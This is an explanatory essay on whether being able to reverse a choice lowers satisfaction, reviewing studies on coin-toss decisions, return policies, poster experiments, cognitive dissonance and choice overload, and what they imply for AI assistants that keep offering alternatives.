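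None of these test takers were using an AI assistant, and most of them changed an answer because they had come to doubt it themselves. An assistant that offers another version may do so whether or not the user has any doubts, so the offer will reach some users who were right the first time as well as those with a guess to reconsider. The exam results support letting people revise, but they are weaker evidence for prompting everyone to do it.

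### Quitting jobs and ending relationships

A wrong answer on a vocabulary test has few consequences, and people might revise larger decisions less wisely. The economist Steven Levitt (2020) tested this in *Heads or Tails* with a website that offered to toss a virtual coin for people struggling with a decision. Before the toss, visitors picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?" and rated their current happiness. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, and Levitt surveyed participants again two and six months after their toss.

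People who made a change were happier later than those who didn't, but that alone is weak evidence that the change made them happier, because people who leave their jobs, for example, differ in many ways from people who stay. The coin toss avoids this problem because the heads and tails groups were alike on average beforehand, so a later difference in happiness between them should come from what the toss assigned them to do.

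A surprising number of people in Levitt's study obeyed the coin. For important decisions, such as leaving a job, ending a relationship or moving house, getting heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. Six months later, those who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. Levitt attributes that difference entirely to the people whose decisions the coin changed. Dividing 0.24 by 0.11 gives a gain of about 2.15 points for each of them, with a range of roughly 0.9 to 3.4 after allowing for error.

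That is a very large effect. At two months, though, the estimate was 0.55 points and too uncertain to rule out no effect. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair or go on a diet, Levitt found no clear effect on happiness at either point. But across both kinds of decision, people who made a change because of the coin were more likely to say at two months that they had decided correctly.

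The estimates for single questions are much rougher. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, more than half the length of the scale, and a good deal of that is probably due to chance.

There are reasons to be careful with the main result too. Most participants came through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to let a coin toss influence decisions such as whether to leave a partner, which may be unusual. Many didn't answer the later surveys, and the six-month result for important decisions is based on 2,874 responses.

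Levitt used reports from friends and relatives to check for some of the resulting biases. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, which would exaggerate how much the coin changed behaviour. The result on happiness would be most distorted if happy people who had got heads were especially likely to reply, but they weren't.

The calculation also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. This could be false if, for example, people who got heads but stayed in their jobs felt for the next six months that they had ignored good advice. In the working paper that preceded the article, Levitt (2016) calls the results "merely suggestive", which seems about right.

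If the result holds, people who are torn about a major change tend to stay put for too long. This supports the case for revising because it concerns happiness, not just correct answers, and involves decisions where a mistake could last for years. It is weaker evidence on whether people benefit from being *able* to revise, since everyone who tossed the coin could already quit or leave, and the coin just pushed some of them to do it.

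The result also applies only to people who were already agonising over a decision, so it doesn't mean that an assistant should ask a contented employee whether she has thought about resigning.

### Returns and cooling-off periods

Governments give buyers some of this freedom by law. In the European Union, people who buy something online can generally cancel the purchase within fourteen days without giving a reason. In the United States, a federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes.

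These rules protect buyers in different ways. The online shopper hasn't touched the sofa, so the fourteen days let her learn what she would have learned in a showroom. Her gain is the option value in Ruth's example. Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner on her doorstep may have watched a full demonstration, and may learn nothing more about it in three days. But a cooling-off period lets her decide again after the salesman has left, which helps if she agreed mainly to end the conversation.

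A right to return can also help people who never use it. A shop that sells uncomfortable sofas will lose more from a generous returns policy than a shop that sells comfortable ones, so it has a reason to improve its sofas or offer less generous terms. Where the law lets shops set their own terms, a generous policy is therefore some evidence that the sofa is good, although a shop can weaken that evidence by making returns difficult.

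If three in ten buyers return their sofas, and each return costs the shop $60 more than the collection fee, the shop has to recover about $26 on every sofa that customers keep. The policy is still a good deal for Ruth, who expected to gain $105 from it, but not for a customer who tried the sofa in the showroom and already knows she likes it, since she pays $26 for a right she won't use.

Return rights also normally expire. Ruth has thirty days to return her sofa, and in that time she will learn most of what she can from sitting on it. Extending the right into a second year would add little for her and cost the shop a lot. An AI assistant has no such deadline and can offer to compare her sofa with newer ones for as long as she owns it.

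A shop could test whether return rights leave buyers better off overall by randomly assigning customers to a final sale or a thirty-day return period, then asking them some months later how well the product suits them and how much they like it. Gilbert and Ebert's poster study was similar in some respects, but the students had seen the posters before choosing, and choosing the wrong poster matters much less than buying the wrong sofa.

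## Whether the reversibility findings hold, and for whom

The claim that people like a choice less when they can undo it rests largely on Gilbert and Ebert's results from 54 students, 25 of whom lived with a photograph and 29 with a poster. Ten later experiments by psychologists in Amsterdam suggest why it might be true. But samples as small as Gilbert and Ebert's can easily give misleading results, and another researcher has since found that some people are happier with a choice they can undo.

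### What 54 students can establish

Gilbert and Ebert gave the size of their effects as a correlation, r, which was .45 for the photographs and .37 for the posters. These are easier to judge as d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which gives about 1.0 for the photographs and 0.8 for the posters. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. If it is right, about 79% of students with a final choice warmed to their poster more than the average student who could swap.

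With 29 people, though, the estimate is very loose. The usual 95% range runs from almost nothing to about 1.5.

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. The table gives the number of people needed for 80% power, a common target, and the power of a study as small as the poster study.

| True effect (d) | People needed in each group for 80% power | Power with 29 people in total |
|---|---|---|
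| 0.8 | 26 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 394 | 8% |

An effect of 0.4 would still matter to a company with millions of customers, but the poster study had less than a one in five chance of finding it.

Low power also makes statistically significant effects look too big. With 29 people, the difference between the groups had to reach about 0.76 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect was 0.4, the study could only have missed it or reported it at nearly twice its real size or more. Journals tend to publish significant results, so readers mostly see the exaggerated ones.

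Both studies reached significance, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the true effect were 0.4 in each, so perhaps the effect is larger. The two results could also be luck, which would be less surprising if other researchers had tried similar experiments, found nothing and not published them.

Another problem with Gilbert and Ebert's photography study is that it excluded seven of the 32 students who lived with a choice, nearly all of them for replying late. Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if everyone stays in the study, and students who take a week to answer an email about their prints may well feel differently about the prints than students who answer the same day.

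Before the experimenter mentioned swapping, the two groups also differed by about half a standard deviation in how strongly they preferred one print. Gaps like this are common in groups of twelve or thirteen. But extreme ratings tend to move back towards the average when people rate something again, so the gap could have produced some of the change that Gilbert and Ebert attributed to reversibility, or hidden some of it.

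The evidence that people don't foresee the effect is weaker still. The poster study had only 31 forecasters, so it would usually have failed to detect a moderate difference in their predictions. To show that people underestimate the effect, Gilbert and Ebert needed to test whether the predicted gap was smaller than the experienced one. They analysed the two separately and reported no such test. In the photography study, they also recruited the forecasters after the other students, so students were not randomly assigned to predict or to live with the choice.

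A larger study that repeated the procedure with a few hundred people and published its analysis plan in advance could resolve most of this. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct or preregistered replication of either experiment. Gilbert and Ebert cite work on reversible decisions going back to 1964, but most of that work concerns what information people look for after deciding.

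Some research on reversibility is in student theses that few people can read. Leiden University's repository lists several closed ones, including Veronika Kovacs's *The irony of decision reversibility*, Joanne Steenks's *Don't put all your eggs in one basket?* and Konstantin Wichmann's *Decision reversibility*. Data from theses like these would help in estimating the true size of the effect, because students have to submit their results whether or not a journal would publish them.

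### The Amsterdam experiments

Lottie Bullens and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked what causes Gilbert and Ebert's result. They proposed that a reversible decision is like an unfinished task, which stays active in a person's mind until she completes it. *Keeping one's options open* (2011), by Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster, reports two experiments on this idea. In the first, thoughts related to a decision came to mind more readily, relative to neutral ones, while people could still change it.

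The other experiment looked at working memory, the limited capacity people use to hold and handle information from moment to moment. People who had made a reversible decision had less of it available and felt more regret. Statistically, the reduction in working memory accounted for the extra regret.

If this is right, having thirty days to change her mind takes up some of Ruth's attention and makes her like the sofa somewhat less, and she may not notice either effect. It would matter a good deal whether her attention is reduced for an hour or for the whole month.

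The link from working memory to regret is less well supported than the rest. The experimenters assigned people to a reversible or a final decision but didn't manipulate working memory. The regret may therefore have come first, since someone who regrets a choice is likely to keep thinking about it, which would also take up working memory. Gilbert and Ebert's photography students also reported thinking about their prints equally often whether or not they could swap them. Both results can be true if a decision stays easy to bring to mind without people consciously dwelling on it, or if people are poor at recalling what they thought about over three days.

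*Reversible decisions* (2013), by the same three psychologists and Joop van der Pligt, reports three studies testing Gilbert's suggestion that people dwell on the good features of a choice when they can't undo it. After a final decision, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily. After a reversible decision, the pattern tended to be the opposite.

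In Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, one of the researchers describes a skiing holiday. The researcher had bought non-returnable skis in a sale and found them perfect. The boots came from a resort shop that would exchange them, and the researcher spent the whole holiday wondering whether they were a little small.

The boots in this example may have been too small. Looking for flaws makes people less satisfied, but it is also how they find out that they should send something back. If the grey sofa is going to hurt Ruth's back, she is much better off noticing in the first thirty days than in the second month. The habit that Bullens and colleagues describe therefore helps explain both why reversible choices please people less and how people benefit from being able to reverse them. It is purely harmful only when the search turns up nothing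 worth acting on, or when the person finds a serious flaw and keeps the thing anyway.

The blog post suggests that this last case is common, because people quickly feel they own what they chose, and exchanging it then feels like a loss. It advises readers to finalise decisions as quickly as possible. That goes further than the evidence, since the experiments compared final decisions with reversible ones, not quick decisions with slow ones. A slow decision can still be final, as when someone takes a month to choose a sofa and then buys it in a final sale.

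*How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014), by Bullens, van Harreveld, Förster and Tory Higgins, reports five further studies. They draw on a distinction between promotion focus, concentrating on possible gains, and prevention focus, concentrating on avoiding mistakes. The researchers expected reversible decisions to strengthen prevention focus more than promotion focus. They measured whether people preferred to approach a goal or avoid failure, worked quickly or accurately, and responded faster to the whole of something or to its details, as well as which product features they wanted. The results generally supported the prediction.

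If Ruth is in this state of mind while she can still return the sofa, she will probably check the seams carefully. She may also enjoy the sofa less, though being careful is not the same as being dissatisfied.

One of the five studies tested whether people feel better about an outcome when the decision encourages their usual focus, whether on caution or on gains. If so, habitually cautious people should be relatively comfortable with reversible decisions, and people who usually think about gains with final ones. A shop that stopped taking returns to give all its customers peace of mind could then make the most cautious ones less happy.

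The ten experiments make Gilbert and Ebert's result more believable because they suggest how it could come about. But they all came from one group, so they are weaker evidence than ten experiments from separate teams would be. Bullens's doctoral thesis, *Having second thoughts* (2013), notes that very few studies had examined the consequences of reversible decisions. The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016) nevertheless said that earlier research had "unequivocally" shown lower satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. That is too strong for a small body of work, and an exception had already been published.

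The University of Amsterdam also reviewed this thesis, along with three others that Jens Förster had supervised, after concerns about some of his other work. Koopman, Oort and Klaassen (2017), in *Evaluating the Scientific Veracity of PhD Theses*, report that Bullens collected all her own data. They found no evidence against her results, but they could not apply their statistical tests, which needed experiments with three groups, because hers had two. Their review therefore adds little reason to trust the three papers. The university's records of the papers carry no retraction notice.

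### Maximisers

The psychologist Rebecca Shiner's 2015 experiment came closest to repeating the poster study. It found the same effect among satisficers but the reverse among maximisers. According to the Association for Psychological Science, she sorted students into the two groups with a questionnaire that included statements such as "I never settle for second best".

This partly supports Gilbert and Ebert, but it also means that the average effect depends on who takes part. If finality pleased satisficers as much as it displeased maximisers, a study with equal numbers of each would show no average effect, and one with mostly satisficers would show a clear one. A company that measured only the average effect among its customers could conclude that return policies don't affect satisfaction, even if they affect nearly every customer's.

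Shiner's result also affects the claim that people ask for reversible choices by mistake. In a follow-up, she described the two versions of the poster study to another group of students and asked which they would prefer. Most, especially maximisers, wanted to be able to swap. If maximisers are happier with reversible choices, they were right to want them. Some of the two-thirds who preferred the reversible version in Gilbert and Ebert's dining-hall survey may have been maximisers who knew what suited them, so the mistake, if there is one, would be limited to the satisficers who preferred it too.

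Some of the most extreme maximisers preferred a final choice, to cope with anxiety about deciding. Perhaps they had learned that they would otherwise spend the month agonising over the two posters. Nobody has shown that final choices would have made them happier, but their preference suggests that people can't be ranked on a single scale from those who should have final choices to those who should have open ones.

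This is limited evidence about AI assistants, which can keep showing a maximiser new options. Shiner's maximisers had nine posters in front of them and a choice of two, and no new posters arrived during the month, so her experiment tested the effect of being able to swap. A maximiser who buys a sofa through an assistant could be glad that she can return it and still be miserable after looking at sixty alternatives.

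The result also needs to be replicated. It concerns one kind of object, and Shiner suggested studying other kinds of decision and whether people's feelings last.

### Taste and quality

*Reversibility* (Ang, Liu and Davvetas, 2020) reports two studies in which being able to reverse a decision lowered satisfaction when people chose on quality. The harm was smaller when they chose on taste. Ruth is choosing on taste when she picks grey over green, and on quality when she judges whether the frame will crack within five years, which she could get wrong.

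One possible reason is that people have more to worry about when they choose by quality than when they choose by taste. If Ruth can return a sofa that may have a weak frame, she has a reason to keep testing the frame. But she is unlikely to discover that she was wrong about liking grey.

But Gilbert and Ebert's original experiments used posters and personal photographs, which look like matters of taste, so if Ang and colleagues are right, the effect should have been weak there. The photography students may have been thinking about quality, because the experimenter had asked them to rate each print's composition and lighting as part of the cover story. But the poster students had only ranked the posters by how much they liked them. The poster result may have been exaggerated, as results from small studies often are, or the difference between taste and quality may be less general than two studies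 suggest.

Testing whether finality affects some kinds of choice more than others takes a large sample. If finality raises satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations for choices of quality and has no effect for choices of taste, researchers would need about 800 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is four times as many as they would need to detect a 0.4 effect that was the same for both kinds of choice.

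If the distinction does hold, reversibility would reduce satisfaction most in the same purchases where it does most to prevent expensive mistakes. A buyer has most to learn about quality after she gets something home, so being able to return it is most valuable when she is choosing on quality. If users' satisfaction matters, then, an assistant couldn't simply tell them to keep their options open on quality and settle quickly on taste.

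Reversibility can also change what people choose. In *The effect of option choice reversibility on product option choices and regrets*, participants imagined buying a condominium and chose its optional features. Those who could change their selections without penalty picked more options and spent more than those whose selections were final. They also expected to be more upset about failing to act than about acting, while those with final selections expected the opposite.

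People were predicting their feelings about a single imagined purchase, so this is weak evidence about how satisfied real buyers are. But it does identify an effect on the choice itself, which Gilbert and Ebert deliberately kept out of the poster study by announcing the exchange policy only after people had chosen. Ruth knows about the thirty days when she orders. She might buy a more expensive sofa because she can return it, and if she then never gets round to returning it, the difference in price is part of what the policy cost her.

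### An experiment with AI users

None of these studies involved an AI assistant. To test whether the effect exists among people who use one, researchers could have an assistant help 1,000 users choose a pair of headphones, which the researchers would then buy and deliver. Half the users, picked at random, would choose between two colours of the same model, and the rest would choose between two models at the same price that differ in sound and battery life. This would compare choices about taste with choices about quality, using the same kind of product for both.

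After each user had chosen, the assistant would tell a random half of each group that the order was final and the other half that they could exchange the headphones for free within a month. The two messages would otherwise use the same words, unlike the two announcements in the poster study. The assistant would then send no further messages, so that reminders and new alternatives couldn't cause any difference.

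Users would rate their headphones after a week, six weeks and six months, without comparing them with the other pair. The rating after six weeks would show whether any harm outlasts the chance to exchange. Before choosing, each user would write down what the headphones were for, so that the researchers could later judge how well the chosen pair suited that purpose.

The researchers would count all users in their randomly assigned groups, including those who made an exchange. Someone who swaps a bad pair for a good one has had the main benefit of an open decision, and leaving her out would make open decisions look worse than they are.

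All the users would fill in a questionnaire on maximising at the start. The researchers would analyse the full range of scores, because dividing people into two groups would hide the extreme maximisers, who may differ from the moderate ones. A further 1,000 users, also picked at random, would make the same choice and predict their ratings without going on to use the headphones. The researchers could then test whether people predict a smaller gap than they experience.

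With 1,000 replies, the estimate of how much finality matters would be accurate to within about 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers should say beforehand how large an effect they would care about. If they chose 0.2 and found 0.05, they could fairly conclude that final orders don't make people noticeably happier with their headphones. They would also have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 between taste and quality.

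Headphones are a poor stand-in for a lot of what people work on with assistants, such as cover letters, which stay editable until someone sends them. The researchers could run a job application exercise in which half the users' letters lock as soon as they approve them, while the other users can keep asking the assistant for changes until Friday. Recruiters who didn't know which letters had been locked would then score them, and the users would say how pleased they were with what they had sent. The experiment would have to report both results, because the letters that stayed open might well score higher but please their writers less.

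## Whether people really come to like what they chose, and whether that is a gain

The worry about returnable purchases assumes that Ruth would grow fonder of the grey sofa if she had to keep it. Psychologists have thought since the 1950s that people tend to grow fonder of things they choose. In 2010, however, two researchers showed that the standard experiment would appear to confirm this even if nobody's liking changed. Better experiments have since found a real but smaller effect, though that doesn't settle whether Ruth would gain anything from it.

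### Brehm's experiment

The standard experiment is from *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) by Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's. Brehm recruited 225 women at the University of Minnesota for what he told them was market research. Each woman looked at eight products worth about $15 to $30, such as a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, and rated how desirable each was from 1 to 8.

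As payment, Brehm let each woman choose one of two products. He said the pair came from a random list, but he had picked it using her ratings. One was always a product she had rated fairly high. For some women the other was rated nearly as high, which made the choice difficult, and for others it was two or three points lower. He boxed the product she chose, tied it with string and put it with her belongings. She then read invented reports about four of the products and rated all eight again. Brehm didn't tell her until the end that she couldn't keep anything, and he says only two or three women seemed to resent it.

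One group of women made a difficult choice and read reports only about other products. After Brehm corrected for ordinary drift in the ratings, they rated the chosen product 0.26 points higher on average than before and the rejected one 0.66 points lower. This 0.92-point widening of the gap is called the spreading of alternatives. The gap widened less after an easy choice, as dissonance theory predicts, since giving up a product should be more uncomfortable when it is nearly as good as the chosen one. But the difference between difficult and easy choices was statistically clear only among women who had read about the two products they chose between.

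Women who received a product as a gift rated it no higher than before, so owning the product wasn't enough to make them like it more.

Brehm also accidentally gave 30 women a choice between similar products, such as a toaster and a sandwich grill. They found difficult choices at least as hard as the other women did, but their ratings of the chosen and rejected products showed less sign of moving apart. Brehm thought this was because someone who picks one of two similar things gives up very little. This could matter for AI assistants, which often suggest many similar products, but each of his comparisons included only 4 to 11 women.

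### Spreading without any change in liking

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), objected that people's choices also reveal what they already liked. Ratings are imprecise, so someone can rate two posters equally when she prefers one of them. Her choice then shows which one she prefers, and she will probably rate that one higher next time, whether or not choosing it affected her.

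Suppose 100 people rate a set of posters out of ten. Each person's true liking for a poster is either 5 or 7, equally often, and never changes. But every rating is one point too high or one point too low, with equal chance. So when someone rates a poster 6, their true liking is equally likely to be 5 or 7.

An experimenter now offers each person two posters that the person rated 6. Each person takes the poster they truly like more, or either one if they like them equally, and then rates both again.

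| Number of people | True liking for the two posters | Average second rating, chosen poster | Average second rating, rejected poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 and 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 25 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All 100 | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Both posters started with a rating of 6, so the chosen one has risen by half a point and the rejected one has fallen by the same amount. Their ratings are now a full point apart, although nobody's liking for either poster has changed.

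Brehm's precautions don't solve this. He based his correction for drift on products that the women hadn't chosen between, so it couldn't allow for what their choices revealed. He also left out 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. Many of them had probably overrated the other product the first time, and their second ratings would have narrowed the original gap. The women who received gifts are not a fair comparison either, because they presumably included some who would also have chosen the product they had rated lower.

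Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran a computer simulation of the experiment in which preferences never changed. Difficult choices still produced clear spreading, and easy ones produced almost none. Imprecise ratings can therefore produce the same pattern that Brehm took as support for dissonance theory. If Ruth rates one sofa 9 and another 3, for example, she will almost certainly pick the first, so her choice reveals hardly anything new about her preferences.

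Chen and Risen also gave a general mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof was incorrect as stated, although a more limited version holds. Neither the example above nor the experiments that followed depend on the proof.

### Experiments that avoid the problem

One solution is to have some people choose only after they have rated everything twice. In the example, they would still show a gap of one point, because their choices would reveal the same preferences. But choosing can't have caused that gap, since they hadn't chosen yet when they gave the ratings. A larger gap among people who choose after the first rating but before the second is then evidence that choosing affects liking.

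Chen and Risen tried this with 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the two prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. Among those who chose after it, the prints moved apart by 1.75 places, and the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in Brehm's way, they excluded students who chose the lower-ranked print, but only from the first group, and got a statistically significant result.

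These students made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they chose, so they may have had little to come to terms with. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The figures were 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. The difference, about 0.38 standard deviations, narrowly missed statistical significance. But with 100 people, Chen and Risen had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, so their results are weak evidence against an effect of that size.

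Another solution is to prevent the choice from reflecting what people already like. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot and colleagues had people rate holiday destinations and then choose between pairs that supposedly flashed up too fast to read. Izuma and Murayama explain that the flashes were nonsense letters. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had picked, but not to those a computer picked for them.

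This could matter for people who choose with an AI assistant. Ruth may grow fonder of the grey sofa if she feels she picked it from a list than if she feels the assistant picked it for her. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a computer that picks at random is a poor model of an assistant that uses details such as the width of her hallway.

In *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), people looked at pairs of photographs and said which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and some explained their choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. When they saw the pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time without a trick, but only 56% of the time after one. Imprecise ratings can't explain this, because many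 people came to prefer a face they had originally turned down.

Researchers have estimated the size of the effect by pooling experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's objection. Izuma and Murayama combined four and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 traditional studies had found 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 experiments with 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40, with a range of 0.32 to 0.49. It found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the estimate.

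This is good evidence that choosing something makes people like it somewhat more than the alternative. It isn't conclusive, because the experiments were small, averaging about 51 people each. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) describes further problems that affect even Chen and Risen's improved method, and questions whether any experiment of this kind can measure dissonance correctly.

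It is less clear how long the effect lasts, which matters a lot for things people keep for years, such as sofas. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports that people still rated holiday destinations they had picked as more desirable three years later. Sharot and colleagues, who ran the study, compared these with choices people made only at the end of the three years. Izuma and Murayama object that people may choose less consistently after such a gap, and that the researchers did not report a significant difference between the two sets of choices at three years.

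Chen and Risen's objection also applies to Gilbert and Ebert's poster study, though less than to Brehm's experiment. Imprecise rankings should have affected students with final and reversible choices equally, so they can't easily explain why the two groups differed. But they make it harder to tell how much each group's liking changed. Imprecision alone should have moved the chosen poster up a little in both groups. Students who could exchange their poster ranked it almost exactly as before, so they may have come to like it slightly less.

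### A failed replication of another dissonance experiment

Psychologists have also tested dissonance theory by having people argue against their own opinions, a method they call induced compliance. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favour of them. If she knew she could refuse, she can't blame the experimenter, so the theory predicts she will ease her discomfort by moving towards the view in her essay. If the experimenter told her to write it, she has an excuse and should change her mind less.

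Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 students. Reminding students that they could refuse made them feel freer but didn't affect their opinions. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, usually higher fees, the reminded students averaged 2.60, compared with 2.66 for students who simply received instructions. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one predicted, whereas an earlier meta-analysis had estimated the effect at 0.81.

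Students in both of these groups supported the policy more than students who wrote about something neutral. The difference between the free group and the neutral group was 0.26 standard deviations. Writing the essay therefore seems to have changed people's minds a little, whether or not they felt free to refuse.

Critics replied that the instructed students still felt moderately free, so the experiment didn't compare free people with unfree ones. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data and found that students who argued against their own view changed their minds only if they reported feeling very free. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that instructed participants in nine earlier studies had reported feeling even freer, and that those results had still been presented as support for the theory.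 They also pointed out that students with strong opinions may feel less free when arguing against them and may also be less likely to change them. The reanalysis can't rule this out because it compares students by how free they said they felt, which the experimenters didn't assign.

Sleegers and colleagues say they tested one method and didn't disprove the theory. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter that Vaidis helped to revise. Nobody in the replication chose between two objects, so its results don't contradict the 43 experiments that Enisman and colleagues combined.

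But the replication should lower confidence in older work on dissonance in general. Sleegers and colleagues looked at 104 earlier studies of induced compliance and found that the median study had 13.5 people per group. Gilbert and Ebert's groups were about the same size.

The replication also casts some doubt on the idea that people come to like what they chose because doing so eases their discomfort. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable than those who wrote a neutral essay. But among those who knew they could refuse, the most uncomfortable supported the policy least. Students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

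Ruth could likewise become fonder of the grey sofa because she thought of reasons for it while choosing. Much of that fondness would then exist by the time she placed the order, and a return policy couldn't prevent it. But people in Sharot's experiment had no reasons for picking one string of nonsense letters over another, and they still grew fonder of the destination they believed they had chosen.

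In 2010, Lee and Schwarz reported in *Science* that washing their hands after a choice stopped people from coming to favour what they had chosen. FORRT's *Washing Away Postdecisional Dissonance* records one attempt to replicate this well-known finding, by Camerer and colleagues in 2018, which also failed. People may still grow fonder of what they choose, but the failure is a reason to be wary of claims that a small physical act can change how someone feels about a decision.

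### Whether growing fonder is a gain

Suppose Maya takes home a poster that was her fourth favourite of nine and can't exchange it. A month later she likes it much more than she did at first. Her friend Daniel turned down a job with fixed hours and took a similar one at a call centre, where the manager keeps staff for an extra unpaid hour most evenings. After a few months he tells people that the late evenings have made the team close, and he means it. Suppose also that neither of them would have come to feel this way if they had thought they could change their minds.

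If well-being is a matter of how happy a person feels, as Jeremy Bentham thought, then Maya has gained because she enjoys her wall more, even though she partly talked herself into it.

The experiments support this less than they seem to, because few of them measured happiness. Brehm told the women that "desirable" meant how useful a product would be to them overall. After a difficult choice, most of the shift came from women rating the rejected product lower, at least among those who read only about other products, and liking that product less needn't make anyone happier.

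Satisfaction ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to how people feel. Johansson and colleagues describe research in which patients said they were less satisfied with their health when the answer options made their symptoms look rare. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations on a rating scale could therefore reflect very little difference in happiness.

Anyone judging Daniel's case by happiness has to ask what he would have done if he hadn't come to like the call centre job. Suppose his happiness there is 5 out of 10, but would be 4 if he hadn't come to like it. In the job with fixed hours, it would be 7. If he would otherwise have moved to that job after six months, he would have averaged 6.25 over two years, so coming to like the call centre has left him 1.25 points worse off. If there were no other job to move to, he would have stayed at 4, so coming to like it has left him a point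 better off. Levitt's coin tosses suggest that people in Daniel's position often stay too long, which would make the first case fairly common.

Other people think someone is better off when she gets what she would want for herself if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. Maya saw all nine posters and isn't mistaken about any of them, so her liking for the one she has probably passes this test. But her preferences have changed, and it isn't obvious which ones should count. The poster was her fourth choice and may now be her second or third. It seems reasonable to go by what she likes now, since she is the one who has to live with the poster and probably wouldn't be bothered to learn how she came to like it.

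Johansson's card trick is a harder case. Someone who prefers a face because she wrongly believes she picked it might well drop that preference when she learns about the trick. This hardly matters with photographs of strangers. But if someone had switched her pension plan in the same way, she would have good reason to want the original back, however satisfied she was with the new one.

Daniel's liking for his job may also depend on a mistake. Perhaps he believes that every call centre keeps its staff late. If learning that staff at the other job go home at five would make him wish he had taken it, his contentment isn't evidence that the call centre suits him. But if he already knows this and stays because he likes his colleagues, the job may be a good one for him despite the hours.

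A third worry is about people who adapt to bad situations. The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have gone without for a long time may learn to want very little, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well they are doing. This worry doesn't apply to Maya, because she hasn't given up anything important and can buy another poster whenever she likes.

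They would be concerned about Daniel even if he were happy. He has stopped objecting to unpaid work, so his manager has less reason to end it, and the next person who joins will probably have to stay late too. A staff survey could also give the firm a good score because people like Daniel have lowered their expectations.

This worry can go too far. Someone who loses the use of her legs and builds a different life she enjoys hasn't fooled herself, and it would be insulting to tell her that her happiness doesn't count. Even Daniel may be wise to make the best of the call centre if he can't find anything else. His contentment is most worrying when it stops him noticing or taking a better job he could get.

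So even if open decisions leave people less satisfied, they don't always leave them worse off. If being able to exchange her poster keeps Maya from coming to like it, she loses a small pleasure and gains almost nothing. But if alerts about other jobs keep Daniel from coming to like the call centre, he may be miserable for a few months and then leave, which could be much better for him than settling in. A study that measured only satisfaction would record a loss in both cases.

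The views differ on cases like Ruth's sofa. Suppose the grey one is slightly worse for her back than the green one would have been, and she has happily decided that all sofas make people stiff. Someone who counts happiness would weigh the stiffness against her pleasure in the sofa, and might conclude that she is doing fine. Someone who counts informed preferences would ask whether she would still choose it if she knew what was causing the stiffness.

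## Whether more AI-generated options overload people

Ruth's assistant gave her ten sofas at a time, but it could have given her sixty just as easily. A long list might do harm before she chooses, through choice overload, while the research on dissonance concerns what happens afterward. Psychologists have found overload in some experiments and the opposite in others, and they can now partly explain why the results differ. Research on AI-written lists is scarcer and weaker.

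### Jam, chocolates and the average experiment

The best-known evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who came over a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but 30% of the shoppers who saw 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

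Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. People with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder, and they rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among people with 6. When offered a box of chocolates or money as payment, 12% of the people who had seen 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had seen 6.

A long list of AI-generated options could overload people because the best ones are often very alike. This makes it hard to choose between them, and the option a person turns down is nearly as good as the one she takes. She may also expect a long list to contain something perfect. But a long list is more likely to include something that suits her, and it shows her what is available without further searching.

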